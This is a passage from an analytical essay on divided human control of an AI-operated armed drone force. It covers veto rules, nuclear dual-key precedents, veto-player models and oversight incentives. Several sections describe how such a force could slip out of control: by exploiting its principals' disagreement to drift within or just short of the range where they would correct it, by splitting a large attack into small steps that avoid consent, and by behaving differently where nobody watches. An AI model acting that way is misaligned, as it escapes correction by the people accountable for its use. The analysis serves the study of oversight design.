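Advocates of the third position think that what each principal can do alone matters more than how many principals there are. They favour an *asymmetric authority rule*, under which any one principal can halt the force but all must consent before it escalates. Escalating means, roughly, attacking new kinds of target, using heavier weapons or fighting in a new place.

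Suppose a president, a legislative committee and an independent commissioner share authority over a fleet of armed drones, and the commissioner has doubts about a planned strike. If any one of them may order anything, the president can launch the strike and the commissioner can call it off, and the drones will follow whichever order arrives last. If all three must agree to everything, the commissioner can prevent the strike, but once she has consented, she cannot stop it alone. Under majority vote, the other two can overrule her before and during the strike. The asymmetric rule lets her prevent the strike or stop it halfway, but not order one by herself.

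### What the arithmetic supports

The reasoning behind the rule comes from economics. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares organizations that accept a project only if every level approves it with organizations that accept it as soon as anyone does. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) extends the comparison to committees that require a set number of approvals. Requiring another approval makes a bad project less likely to be accepted but a good one more likely to be rejected.

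The same logic applies to a force with n principals who judge independently. If each wrongly approves an escalation with probability p, and all must approve, a wrongful escalation goes ahead with probability pⁿ. If each needlessly halts the force with probability q, and any one can halt it, a needless halt occurs with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, since the force avoids one only when all n refrain. For three principals who each err 5% of the time, a wrongful escalation goes ahead in 0.0125% of cases (0.05³, or one in 8,000), while a needless halt occurs in about 14.3% (1 − 0.95³, or one in seven).

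The table compares the four rules for three principals, assuming that each makes every kind of mistake 5% of the time.

| Rule | Wrongful escalation goes ahead | Needed escalation fails | Needless halt occurs | Needed halt fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may order anything | 14.3% | 0.0125% | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| All must agree to everything | 0.0125% | 14.3% | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
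| Asymmetric authority rule | 0.0125% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0.0125% |

Under the asymmetric rule, the force very rarely fights when it should not, but it often stays idle when it should fight. Majority vote produces far fewer mistakes in total, so the asymmetric rule is worth having only if unwarranted violence is much worse than unwarranted inaction.

Sah and Stiglitz's model shows how harmful an unjustified escalation must be to warrant requiring approval from all three principals instead of two. The stricter rule changes the outcome only when exactly two approve. If each principal independently errs 5% of the time, that happens with 13.5% of justified escalations and 0.7% of unjustified ones. The stricter rule therefore blocks 19 justified escalations for every unjustified one, if the two kinds of proposal are equally common. It is better than majority vote only if an unjustified escalation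 does at least 19 times as much harm as a justified one does good. By the same reasoning, letting one principal halt the force is better than requiring two only if missing a needed halt is at least 19 times as bad as halting needlessly.

A nuclear strike could easily pass that test, but moving a drone patrol ten kilometres would probably fail it. Adding principals makes the test much harder to pass. With five principals and the same error rates, requiring unanimity instead of four approvals is worthwhile only if the harm is at least 6,859 times the benefit. Sah and Stiglitz found that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the number should grow more slowly than the committee. Consultation also takes longer with more members. If each member needs a minute to pass on what he knows, three members need three minutes when everyone listens at once. When they talk in pairs,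 three members need six minutes and five need twenty.

The model assumes that committee members want the same things and differ only in their judgement, but divided principals want different things. A legislator who opposes a war will halt it whenever she has the power to, rather than one time in twenty by mistake. Under the asymmetric rule, the principal most reluctant to fight decides whether the fighting continues. Some advocates would welcome that, but it is a political choice that the error rates cannot justify.

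### When the principals fail together

The one-in-8,000 figure assumes that the principals' errors are independent. If each still errs 5% of the time, but a fifth of those errors come from a false report that deceives all three at once, a wrongful escalation goes ahead just over 1% of the time. That is about 80 times as often as with independent errors, and adding a fourth principal makes almost no difference. If all their errors come from the same source, the rate is 5%, the same as with a single principal. Correlated errors also undermine the protection against missing a needed halt, since a report that conceals a massacre from one principal may conceal it from all of them.

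A second weakness is that each principal may check less carefully because the others are checking too. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* similarly argues that adding guards at nuclear facilities may make them less secure. He gave three reasons: the guards can share a common failure, each can leave the work to the others, and people who feel safer can take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, added other arguments, including that guards may stop believing they are valued members of a team. But he concluded that none of these arguments rules out a substantial benefit from extra guards.

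The arithmetic partly supports Bunn. If sharing the decision made three principals careless enough to each err 20% of the time instead of 5%, a wrongful escalation would still go ahead only 0.8% of the time. Each would have to err about 37% of the time before the three together did worse than one careful principal. Carelessness therefore threatens the rule less than a shared source of information does, as long as each principal does some checking of his own.

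### Two people and two keys

Nuclear forces have used divided consent for decades. Under the *two-person rule*, nobody may work alone on a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) says the rule ensures that a lone individual cannot perform "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". It allows exceptions for emergencies that immediately threaten people or the weapon's security. An older U.S. Air Force instruction also requires each team member to be able to detect the other's mistakes promptly. A legislator who must approve an AI system's instructions but cannot understand them would fail that requirement.

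The United States applies the rule twice to its Minuteman missiles, which it keeps in underground silos. Two officers in a control centre must turn their keys together, and the switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot reach both. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, a launch then needs a second "vote" from another control centre or an airborne command post.

These officers check whether the president's order is genuine, not whether it is wise, so they are not extra principals. One crew cannot halt an authorized launch, because several control centres can override one that tries to block it, as Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article. The designers wanted to prevent unauthorized launches without letting a single reluctant crew stop an authorized one, so they rejected the asymmetric rule at the crew level.

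Thor missiles in Britain came closer to it, because two governments shared the decision to launch. Under an agreement of February 1958, the United States stationed 60 of them in eastern England and the Midlands, each with a 1.44-megaton warhead and a range of 1,500 miles. According to *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000), the Royal Air Force operated the missiles while American officers kept custody of the warheads, and each country sent launch orders through its own channel. A British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Either government could prevent a launch by withholding its key.

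The pressure to be ready quickly weakened this arrangement. Planners originally meant to store the warheads apart from the missiles, which would then have taken 24 to 57 hours to prepare. But British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and a missile with its warhead fitted could be ready in 15 minutes. The decision to fit the warheads came in May 1960. An American official had warned Secretary of State Christian Herter that the United States could hardly claim exclusive custody when its only real control was one of the keys.

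The keys were not entirely reliable. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, which led the manufacturer and the US Air Force to modify all of them. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the dual keys was "a game we all played", apparently to expose weaknesses. Twigge and Scott think it is perhaps not impossible that British crews could have armed their missiles without American consent during a crisis. They consider an American override of the British veto virtually inconceivable, since only one American took part in each launch.

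A lock can also fail because the people who use it make it easy to open. Blair, a former launch officer, said that until 1977 crews had to set the panel that unlocked their Minuteman missiles to eight zeroes, a code they all knew (Blair 2015). The Air Force denies that anyone used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. If Blair is right, the lock gave almost no protection against the crews. An AI-operated force could have the same problem if a president and a legislature each held a code but the same technicians maintained both.

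### Consent to using nuclear weapons first

An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. *How to limit presidential authority to order the use of nuclear weapons* (Gronlund, Wright and Fetter, 2018) reports that President Nixon was drinking heavily during the Watergate scandal and that many advisers considered him unstable. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the Joint Chiefs of Staff to pass any emergency order from the president through him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. As CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, points out, Schlesinger had no legal authority to intervene, so nobody knows what the officers would have done if Nixon had ordered an attack.

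Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu want Congress to share the decision to launch a nuclear first strike. They first introduced their bill in 2016, under President Obama, according to the Council for Livable World's *Senator Markey and Rep. Lieu Introduce the Restricting First Use* (2017). The latest version, the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, would bar federal spending on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike in the declaration. Both chambers sent the bill to committee in January 2025, and neither appears to have acted on it since.

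Blair saw a weakness in relying on a declaration of war. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, he imagined a conflict that lasts for years before a president makes an ill-conceived decision to use nuclear weapons. If Congress had authorized a nuclear strike at the start, its consent would be years out of date. An AI-operated force could often have the same problem, because principals would have to approve many of its actions in advance.

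*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) would keep the launch decision within the executive branch. The defence secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal, though either could delegate the task. *Unchecked and Unbalanced* (2019) supports a similar requirement and opposes, on constitutional and strategic grounds, a stronger role for Congress. It argues that the two officials' agreement would give a president political and legal cover and spare officers from judging a launch order's legality themselves.

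Betts and Waxman expect the requirement to prevent reckless orders and make justified ones more effective. Officers may refuse an order they doubt. Certification would give them grounds to obey, and its absence would give them legal grounds to refuse. The extra approvals would also make it harder for a hacker or a rogue aide to inject a false order. For an AI-operated force, this protection might be the most valuable part, since software may have no doubts for certification to resolve.

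The president appoints both certifying officials and can dismiss them, so they may not act as independent principals. Gronlund (2025) instead proposes requiring agreement from officials in the line of succession, which begins with the vice president, the speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate. At least one congressional leader would then have to agree to a nuclear strike, unless several top officials were dead or incapacitated. The vice president runs on the president's ticket, and the congressional leaders may belong to the president's party, but the president cannot dismiss any of them.

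### When stopping is the dangerous act

All these arrangements treat inaction as safe. That is usually reasonable for a nuclear first strike, since a country that holds off today can normally reconsider tomorrow. It is much less reasonable for a force already in battle. If a principal halts the drones covering a retreat, the soldiers on the ground may die, and if a principal halts missile defense, incoming missiles get through.

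Repeated decisions make needless halts more likely. If three principals review an operation once a day, with the same 5% error rate as earlier and independent mistakes each day, the chance of at least one needless halt is about 79% after ten days and 99% after thirty. In peacetime, a needless halt may mean losing an afternoon's patrol. If it happens under attack, it could do far more than one nineteenth as much harm as a missed halt, and in that case majority vote is the better rule even if every principal acts in good faith.

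An enemy could also exploit the rule to keep the force idle while he attacks. Suppose an intruder has a one in ten chance of stealing each of three principals' codes. He has a 0.1% chance of getting all three and making the force escalate, but a 27% chance of getting at least one and halting it. He might also halt it by bribing or blackmailing one principal.

He could block an escalation without stealing anything, by cutting one principal's communications. An ordinary breakdown might be enough. Sir Kenneth Cross, who led the RAF's Bomber Command during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, recalled trying repeatedly to reach the Air Ministry in London and the American Strategic Air Command and getting no answer. His senior air staff officer remembered continuous contact with both. Twigge and Scott report both accounts. If Cross was right, an RAF commander who operated nuclear missiles under joint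 control could not reach either government's headquarters during the crisis.

### What counts as escalation

A human commander can usually tell that bombing a capital is an escalation and that returning fire is not, but a machine needs a definition of escalation, and that definition determines when the other principals have a say. Markey and Lieu define a first-use strike as a nuclear attack that the president orders before the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or certain allies. Their definition replaces a difficult judgement with a step that other people can check. But if the two officials wrongly confirm an attack, whether by mistake or to please the president, Congress loses its veto.

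Escalation is harder to define for conventional forces, where wars often grow in small steps. A fleet might extend its patrol by five kilometres, then fire on radars that track it, then on the batteries those radars guide. Together these steps might start a new war, even though none of them looks like one by itself. If the AI system decides which steps need consent, it partly controls its own supervision, and a system trained to complete missions might learn to divide a large attack into small ones.

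One solution is to list what the force may do and count everything else as escalation. The principals could agree on an area, types of target, weapons and a total number of strikes, and the force would need their consent to go beyond any of these limits. The limit on strikes would stop it from dividing a large attack into many small ones. The force would sometimes need consent for harmless acts, such as leaving the area to avoid a storm, but an auditor could check whether it had kept to the list. The principals might find it as hard to agree on the list as to agree on the war.

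### Halts that end

If restarting a halted force counts as escalation, it needs every principal's consent, so one principal can end an operation permanently by halting it once. If any one principal can restart the force, the president can cancel the commissioner's halt a second later. The rule must therefore also specify how a halt ends. If a force stays halted because its principals disagree about restarting it, the result is *lock-in*, where a policy persists because nobody can get enough agreement to replace it.

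Time limits are a possible compromise. For example, any one principal could stop the force for an hour, after which it would resume its old orders unless a majority extended the halt. With the earlier error rates, one decision in seven would still produce a needless halt, but only 0.7% would produce one that lasted more than an hour. An hour can still be long enough to lose a battle, and a justified halt would lapse 0.7% of the time, whereas without a time limit it would fail one time in 8,000. A principal who opposed the whole operation could keep halting it every hour, so repeated halts would need a second supporter.

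Each type of machine also needs a safe default state when halted, such as flying home or defending itself without advancing. A supply truck can park, but if a drone lands wherever it is, the enemy may get its software. Some weapons have no safe default state after launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2019) points out that nobody can recall a nuclear missile in flight or order it to self-destruct. Thor crews could pause the countdown eight minutes before launch, with the missile unfuelled, or two minutes before, with it fuelled, but not later.

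The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* describes two useful defaults for Minuteman missiles. In peacetime they are aimed at the open ocean, to limit the harm from an accidental launch. Crews must also send the system a signal every six hours. If they don't respond to its prompt within ten minutes, the missiles start monitoring for a launch command from an airborne command post. The crews' silence therefore changes who can give the order, but the missiles still do not fire without a valid code.

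Similar succession rules could keep an enemy from paralysing a force by isolating one principal. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already tracks the officials in the presidential line of succession, and the Union of Concerned Scientists wants to use that system to reach the people who would have to consent to a nuclear launch. If each of three principals is unreachable 10% of the time, at least one is unreachable 27% of the time. Giving each a deputy with the same authority cuts this to 3%. But the extra codes also help a thief, as they do when a single commander has a deputy. The thief's chance of making the force escalate rises from 0.1% to 0.7%, and the chance of halting it rises from 27% to 47%.

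Most proposals on nuclear weapons avoid dangerous delay under attack by exempting defence. Jonas and McWhorter observe that they generally distinguish between using nuclear weapons first and responding to an attack. Betts and Waxman would drop their certificates "under conditions of enemy attack", but do not say whether a conventional attack would be enough. The Markey–Lieu exemption covers only a confirmed nuclear strike. For an AI-operated force, the exemption would have to let defences against incoming missiles fire without fresh consent, and also prevent any single principal from switching them off. There is a precedent for the second requirement in the Minuteman system, where several control centres can override one.

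The exemption creates a new way around the rule. A leader who wants to attack can claim to be defending the country, and a false warning can deceive every principal and remove the need to ask them. The safest exemption would cover only weapons already on their way. The force could then shoot down a missile without asking anyone, but would need every principal's consent to strike the base that launched it. Commanders would object that the base may fire again before every principal has responded.

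## Why disagreement gives an agent latitude and freezes its conduct

Advocates of a single chain of command claim that an agent with two masters can get its own way by playing one against the other. In political scientists' models of American agencies, whether this happens depends less on the number of principals than on how far apart their wishes are and what each can do alone. Disagreement gives an agent *latitude*, the freedom to act on its own preferences without anyone overruling it. Disagreement also makes the agent's conduct hard to change, even when the agent never meant to exploit the disagreement.

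The model below borrows from three sources. Ferejohn and Shipan (1990), studying Congress's influence over agencies, let the agency act first and then asked whether the politicians would reverse it. Hammond and Knott (1996) worked out which policies are safe from reversal when a president and several parts of Congress share control. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, extended this reasoning to whole political systems by identifying their *veto players*, the people or bodies who must agree before the status quo can change.

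### Two principals on one scale

In a simple example, a drone force's engagement rules are rated from 0 to 100 by how permissive they are. At 0, the drones never fire without a fresh human order, and at 100 they fire at anything their software classifies as hostile. The president wants 30, the legislature wants 70, and each prefers settings closer to its own ideal. Nobody can change the rules unless both agree.

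If the rules start at 20, both principals find them too strict. The president would accept anything up to 40, which is as far above his ideal as 20 is below it. The legislature would accept any increase. They can therefore agree on any setting between 20 and 40. Tsebelis calls the alternatives that could replace the status quo its *winset*, and uses the size of the winset to measure how easily policy can change.

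If the rules start at 50, the winset is empty because any increase takes them further from the president's ideal and any decrease takes them further from the legislature's. The same is true of every setting from 30 to 70.

An agent can exploit this. Suppose the rules are at 40 and the force starts to behave as if they were at 60. The president wants the force to return to 40. But the legislature's ideal is 70, so the force's conduct is now 10 points from that ideal instead of 30, and the legislature refuses to move it back, even to 59.

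An agent that wants 55 can choose it, but one that wants 90 should stop at 70, because going further gives its principals a shared reason to correct it. If it chose 80, both principals would prefer anything between 60 and 80, and a president who drafted the correction could bring the force down almost to 60. If it chose 90, he could bring it down almost to 50. Divided principals therefore lose control over where the agent settles between their two ideals, but they can still keep it from going beyond them.

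The agent's latitude is 40 points, the distance between the principals. If they both wanted 50, it would have none. In practice, even principals who agree leave the agent some latitude, because correcting it takes effort. If each principal will make that effort only for a gain of more than five points, the stable range widens from 30–70 to 25–75, while a single principal at 30 would tolerate anything from 25 to 35.

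### Changing who can give orders

If the president can correct the agent without the legislature, he returns the force to 30 whatever the agent does, so the agent has no latitude. A commander in chief has roughly this power over matters that a direct order can settle. American presidents have also gained power over civilian agencies. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in the summer of 2026, the Supreme Court held that the president may remove the heads of independent agencies at will (Nixon 2026, *The Unaccountability Trap in Government*). But where only a new law can change the rules, the president still needs the legislature.

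The legislature, treated here as one chamber for simplicity, can sometimes override the president's veto. If the member whose vote completes the two-thirds majority wants 50, that majority can loosen rules set at 40 over the president's objection. Only settings from 50 to 70 are then stable, so the agent's latitude falls to 20 points.

If either principal can issue any order alone, no setting is stable. Suppose the president orders 30 and the legislature orders 70. A force that always obeys the latest order will swing between the two. It has no latitude, but nobody can rely on it. A force that may choose which order to obey will side with the legislature if it prefers 60. It could recover all 40 points of latitude if its principals accepted any setting between 30 and 70 as an honest attempt to reconcile their orders.

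Under the asymmetric authority rule, either principal can tighten the engagement rules, but both must agree to loosen them. The president will tighten any setting above 30, and both will agree to loosen any setting below it. Only 30 is stable, so the agent has no latitude, and the president, as the stricter principal, gets exactly what he wants. This should reassure anyone worried about a runaway force, but the legislature may think 30 leaves the troops badly protected.

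### Adding a veto player

If a court also has a veto and wants 50, nothing changes. The settings from 30 to 70 were already stable, and if the setting were outside that range, the court would approve any correction that the president and legislature both wanted. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) calls this the *absorption rule*: a new veto player whose wishes lie between those of the existing ones makes no difference. If the court instead wants 85, the stable range runs from 30 to 85 and the agent's latitude grows to 55 points.

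Tsebelis illustrates the absorption rule with France. When a president's own side controls parliament, he adds no real obstacle to its plans. But when François Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign the government's ordinances, so the majority had to pass the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. The rule also explains why adding officials from a president's own party may do little to restrain him.

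The table collects the results for a president who wants 30 and a legislature that wants 70.

| Who can change the engagement rules | Stable settings | Agent's latitude |
|---|---|---|
| President and legislature together | 30 to 70 | 40 points |
| The same two plus a court that wants 50 | 30 to 70 | 40 points |
| The same two plus a court that wants 85 | 30 to 85 | 55 points |
| President and legislature together, or two thirds of the legislature | 50 to 70 | 20 points |
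| President alone | 30 | None |
| Either one to tighten, both to loosen | 30 | None |
| Either one alone | None | None if the latest order wins |

A legislature can also contain its own veto players. Suppose a committee wants 60 and the full chamber wants 70, and no bill reaches the chamber without the committee's approval. If the committee releases a bill, the chamber will amend it to 70. An agent at 55 is safe because the committee prefers 55 to 70 and so will not release a bill. Every setting from 50 to 70 is safe for the same reason, even if the president has no say.

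Wikisum's *Shipan*, a set of student notes on Shipan's later work, describes this case and another in which the agency gets nothing because its preferred policy lies beyond the full chamber's. The committee then always releases a bill, and the chamber gets the policy it prefers. Wikisum's *Congressional influence on administrative agencies*, a set of notes on an earlier chapter by Ferejohn and Shipan, says that an agency may not fear legislation if it knows that its committee is sympathetic.

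### Bargaining over more than one issue

A single scale exaggerates the latitude that two principals give an agent, because real principals can trade one issue for another. A second scale could measure how far from base the drones may fly. Suppose the president wants 30 on both scales and the legislature wants 70. The force starts at 40 on both, then its permissiveness drifts to 60.

The president cannot get the drift reversed without a concession, but he can offer longer flights in return. Both principals would prefer 50 on each scale to the current 60 and 40, because each would then be about 28 points from its ideal instead of 32, measured in a straight line across the two scales. This bargain would undo half of the drift.

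With two principals and two issues, the only stable policies lie on the straight line between the principals' ideals, and an agent is unlikely to land there by accident. Adding a third veto player whose ideal lies off that line expands the stable set to a triangle, and the agent can settle anywhere inside it. Hammond and Knott used a model with two issues and found that the set of stable policies grows with the number of principals. A president who must bargain with one united legislature may therefore control an agent reasonably well, but will find it much harder if the House, the Senate and a court each have a veto and want different things.

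Legislatures are also less rigid than these points suggest. A chamber decides by majority vote, and different majorities may accept different bargains. Tsebelis shows that small changes can therefore pass even when three individuals with the same average views would be deadlocked. He thinks this explains why President Clinton's ambitious healthcare plan failed in Congress while smaller reforms later passed.

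### How latitude becomes lock-in

The settings an agent can safely choose are the ones its principals cannot agree to replace, so the disagreement that gives the agent latitude also locks in its choice. According to the publisher's summary of Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002), countries where policy is hard to change also tend to have independent courts and bureaucracies. Judges and officials can choose among policies that the politicians cannot overturn.

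Some of the best evidence for lock-in comes from economic policy. Tsebelis cites Robert Franzese's finding that rich countries with many veto players tended to keep their existing budget patterns. Italy, with high debt, kept running high deficits, while Switzerland, with low debt, kept its deficits low. Daniel Treisman found a similar pattern in inflation across 87 countries during the 1970s and 1980s. Federalism, which adds veto players, was associated with persistently low inflation in advanced economies and persistently high inflation in developing ones.

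These comparisons are between countries that differ in many other ways, and none concerns an army. A change of rules within the European Union is more persuasive. Until the mid-1980s, each national government could in practice block a European law. The Single European Act of 1987 let a large majority of governments pass many laws, and according to Tsebelis, the union adopted hundreds of measures and completed its single market within five years. The governments also wanted a single market by then, so the voting rule may not be the only cause.

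Tsebelis declines to say whether lock-in is good or bad, because that depends on what is locked in. The first version of an AI-operated force to enter service therefore matters a great deal. Divided principals will protect a cautious version from a reckless president, but they may be unable to make a reckless version cautious.

*Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* observes that scholars take for granted that more veto players make a government better at keeping commitments and worse at adapting. This trade-off may not always hold. Principals who expect to work together for years can trade favours, so a legislature might accept stricter rules now in return for the president's support on a later bill. They could also agree in advance on how the rules will change if circumstances do. Both kinds of deal require some trust that the other side will keep its word after the next election.

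Another objection is that divided principals can foresee the agent's latitude and will write detailed laws to remove it, as the political scientist Terry Moe expects. Tsebelis replies that they can write such detail only where they agree and will leave the rest of the law vague.

### Behaviour that nobody chose

In an AI-operated force, the status quo is whatever the machines in service actually do. Suppose developers train drones in a simulation where vehicles that speed up near a convoy nearly always turn out to be attackers. The principals have approved engagement rules at 40, but in the field the drones fire on speeding vehicles so readily that they behave as if the rules were set at a looser 60. A legislature that always wanted looser rules now has them, although no official decided on the change, and it has little reason to approve retraining that would bring the drones back to 40.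 It can hide this motive by saying that the evidence is incomplete and asking for another study.

Whether the president is stuck depends on what the principals must agree to change. If nobody may alter the software without joint approval, the accidental change stays in place. If changes in behaviour need joint approval, a force that behaves as if at 60 is breaking the rules, and either principal can insist that it return to 40. The second arrangement is clearly better, but it depends on measuring the force's behaviour. The legislature might argue that the drones are still following the approved rules and are firing more often only because there are more attackers.

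Someone other than the machine may also have latitude. If a supplier's engineers can retrain the drones without triggering a vote, they can choose any setting between 30 and 70, and the principals will not agree to reverse the change. Trump's June 2026 memorandum bans unapproved changes, which protects the executive against its contractors but gives Congress no say in what the executive approves.

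### Expiry dates and reversion rules

Tsebelis notes that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo", because what matters is the outcome if the veto players fail to agree. Usually the old policy continues, but a law can specify something else. A Cato Institute article on the Federal Trade Commission describes *sunset laws*, which end a programme unless Congress renews it, for example every five years. Congress then has to act to keep the programme rather than to change it. The Constitution's two-year limit on army funding works similarly.

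Suppose authority to operate the drone force expires every year, and the drones stay on the ground (a setting of 0) until both principals renew it. If the agent drifts from 40 to 60, it can stay there for a year at most. When the authority expires, the president prefers any setting between 0 and 60 to a grounded force, and the legislature prefers any positive setting, so any setting between 0 and 60 is better for both than leaving the drones grounded.

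But the result depends heavily on who drafts the renewal. If the president makes the final offer, he will propose 30, and the legislature will accept it to avoid having no force. If the legislature makes the final offer, it can get almost 60. The expiry date therefore shifts power from the agent to whoever writes the bill. Each side also has a reason to hold out until the last day, and if neither gives way, the country loses its drones on a date its enemies know in advance.

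A *reversion rule* can set a milder default by returning the force to the last version both principals approved if they cannot agree on how to handle a drift. Software has an advantage here because engineers can reload an old program exactly, whereas nobody can restore an army's habits of five years ago. With the default at 40, an agent that drifts to 60 gains nothing, because the president can demand the old version back.

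However, 40 lies inside the range where the principals are deadlocked, so the approved rules stay frozen. Restoring the old version removes the agent's latitude but doesn't unfreeze the rules. It may also be dangerous if the enemy has since learned how to deceive the old version, or if the newer version fixed a serious fault. Grounding the force can end both the latitude and the freeze, but it risks leaving the country undefended.

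As an alternative, Tsebelis suggests giving one body sole authority over areas that need quick decisions. The United States did this when it delegated monetary policy to an independent agency. A technical board could correct faults in the drones on its own, while new permissions would still need both principals' approval. The board would then have some latitude, because it would decide what counted as a fault.

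All these remedies assume that politicians actually lose control. The Cato Institute article raises the possibility that Congress already has substantial and regular influence over agencies, in which case sunset laws would not help much.

### Rewards that cancel out

Besides permitting or forbidding actions, principals can reward and punish. Economists use the term *common agency* for cases where several principals each try to influence one agent. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston began analyzing incentives in such cases in 1986. Avinash Dixit later used their analysis to explain why public agencies rarely tie pay closely to results, as Gailmard recounts in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (2009).

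The simplest problem is that rewards can cancel out. Suppose the president gives a commander ten points towards promotion for each target destroyed, and the legislature takes away nine because every strike risks killing civilians. The net reward is one point per target, so the commander has almost no reason to care about either principal's wishes and will probably do what he would have done anyway.

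Incentives can weaken even when the principals want the same result. In a basic version of the common agency model, the principals can see what the agent achieves but not how hard it tried, and luck affects the result. An agent that dislikes risk needs extra pay to accept a reward that depends partly on luck. If n principals each set their own reward, the combined reward gives the agent a fraction 1/(1 + nR) of the value of its results. R is larger when luck matters more, when the agent dislikes risk more, or when extra effort gets harder more quickly.

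If R is 1, a single principal would offer the agent half the value of its results as an incentive. Two principals would together offer a third, and three a quarter. They offer too little because each principal weighs only his own share of the benefit against the full cost of exposing the agent to more risk.

Gailmard finds another loss when the agent knows something its principals do not. In his model, two legislative committees value a project, but only the agency doing the work knows how difficult it is. An efficient agency can pretend the work is hard and collect a generous reward for little effort. A single overseer would limit this overpayment by demanding somewhat less effort from an agency that says the work is hard. When two committees set their rewards separately, each makes this reduction, so the total reduction doubles and the agency works less than either committee would like.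 If the committees know the true difficulty, they can get as much effort as a single well-informed overseer.

### Leaving the inspection to someone else

Gailmard identifies a second problem. Audits are expensive, and if both committees will learn the result, each would rather let the other pay. Suppose the truth is worth 10 to each committee and a perfectly reliable audit costs 15. The audit is worth 20 to the two committees together, so they should buy it, but neither will spend 15 to gain 10. If the audit cost 8, one committee would buy it and the other would benefit without paying.

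Better audits can leave the committees worse off. Suppose finding the truth is worth 10 to each of two committees, and an audit costs 2 and has a 70% chance of finding it. If one committee pays for an audit, a second audit raises the chance of success from 70% to 91%, which is worth 2.1 to the other committee, so it pays too. If each audit instead has an 80% chance of success, a second one would raise the chance from 80% to 96%, which is worth only 1.6, so the second committee doesn't pay. The chance of finding the truth then falls from 91% to 80%, and the committees' combined benefit, net of audit costs, falls slightly from 14.2 to 14.

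Divided control produces the independent inspections its advocates count on only if each principal pays for its own. Inspecting an advanced AI system takes scarce experts and a great deal of computing power, so a legislature might well rely on the executive's tests. In Gailmard's model, committees rely on one another's audits even though they share the same goals. Committees that distrust each other have a stronger reason to pay for their own audits, since they may not believe each other's findings.

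There are partial solutions. Party leaders can assign the work, and committees that deal with each other for years can take turns. Congress can also lower the cost of inspection for its members, and Gailmard suggests interpreting its 1946 expansion of committee staff this way. In the first example, a budget that cut a committee's cost from 15 to 8 would get the audit done.

Divided oversight seems to make administration worse, though neglected audits may not be the only reason. Political Science Now's *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and Development* summarizes a study of nearly half a million Indian villages, which found that officials ran a public programme about ten per cent better when oversight was not split among many politicians.

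### Where machines may not fit the theory

These models describe officials who know what they want and can predict how politicians will react, but an AI system might do neither. If it has no preference about how permissive the engagement rules should be, its drift may go in any direction, and it will not stop at 70 to avoid uniting its principals against it. An accidental jump to 95 would be alarming, but both principals would want to correct it.

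Rewards may also work differently for machines. Gailmard points out that committees influence officials partly by embarrassing them in public, which matters to people with careers and subordinates. A machine has no career, and it may not dislike risk either. If it doesn't, R is zero and adding principals does not weaken the combined reward. But if developers train a system on approval from two principals who want opposite things, the principals' ratings can still cancel out. The system's behaviour would then depend on details of its training that neither principal thought about.

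The model also assumes that both principals can see the agent's position. An AI system could behave as if the rules were set at 40 in open desert and at 80 in a crowded city, and nobody might notice until it had fought in both. Until someone does, the agent can move outside the range from 30 to 70 without being corrected. Copying makes this worse, because when every machine drifts in the same way, the principals have no unchanged machine for comparison.

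Software should be easier to correct than people. In the first model, easier correction would narrow the stable range from 25–75 back towards 30–70, but no further. The remaining 40 points come from the principals' disagreement, so better engineering cannot remove them. Lock-in also does not require an AI with goals of its own. If a training error leaves a force at 60, the president and the legislature will be no more able to agree on moving it than if a disobedient general had put it there.

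## Whether agencies and armed services have exploited divided oversight

In the spatial model, an agent can choose any policy between the ones its two principals prefer, because they cannot agree to change it. The historical record is messier because principals have unequal powers, and officers lobby, leak and sometimes lose their jobs.

Deborah Avant made the standard argument about armed forces in *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994), which compares the British and American armies in small wars. The British army answered to a cabinet that also led the majority in parliament, and it adapted to fighting guerrillas in Malaya. The US Army answered to both a president and a Congress, and in Vietnam it largely kept to the conventional methods it preferred, although President Kennedy had pressed it to prepare for guerrilla war. Much of the vocabulary comes from Peter Feaver's *Armed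 Servants* (2003), in which an officer "works" when he does what civilians want in the way they want it, and "shirks" when he follows his own preferences. Feaver mostly treats the government as a single principal, but in his terms the standard argument is that a military with divided principals can shirk more, because it can play the president and Congress off against each other.

### Three disputes over the US Air Force

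Harnly (2021), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested this claim on three disputes between the president and Congress over the Air Force. She separated the advice a service gives before a decision from the way it carries the decision out. At the advice stage, she counted the Air Force as having more latitude the closer the final policy came to the service's recommendation. At the execution stage, she looked at the wording of the policy, since a service has more latitude when its instructions are vague, slow to take effect, short-lived or hard to enforce.

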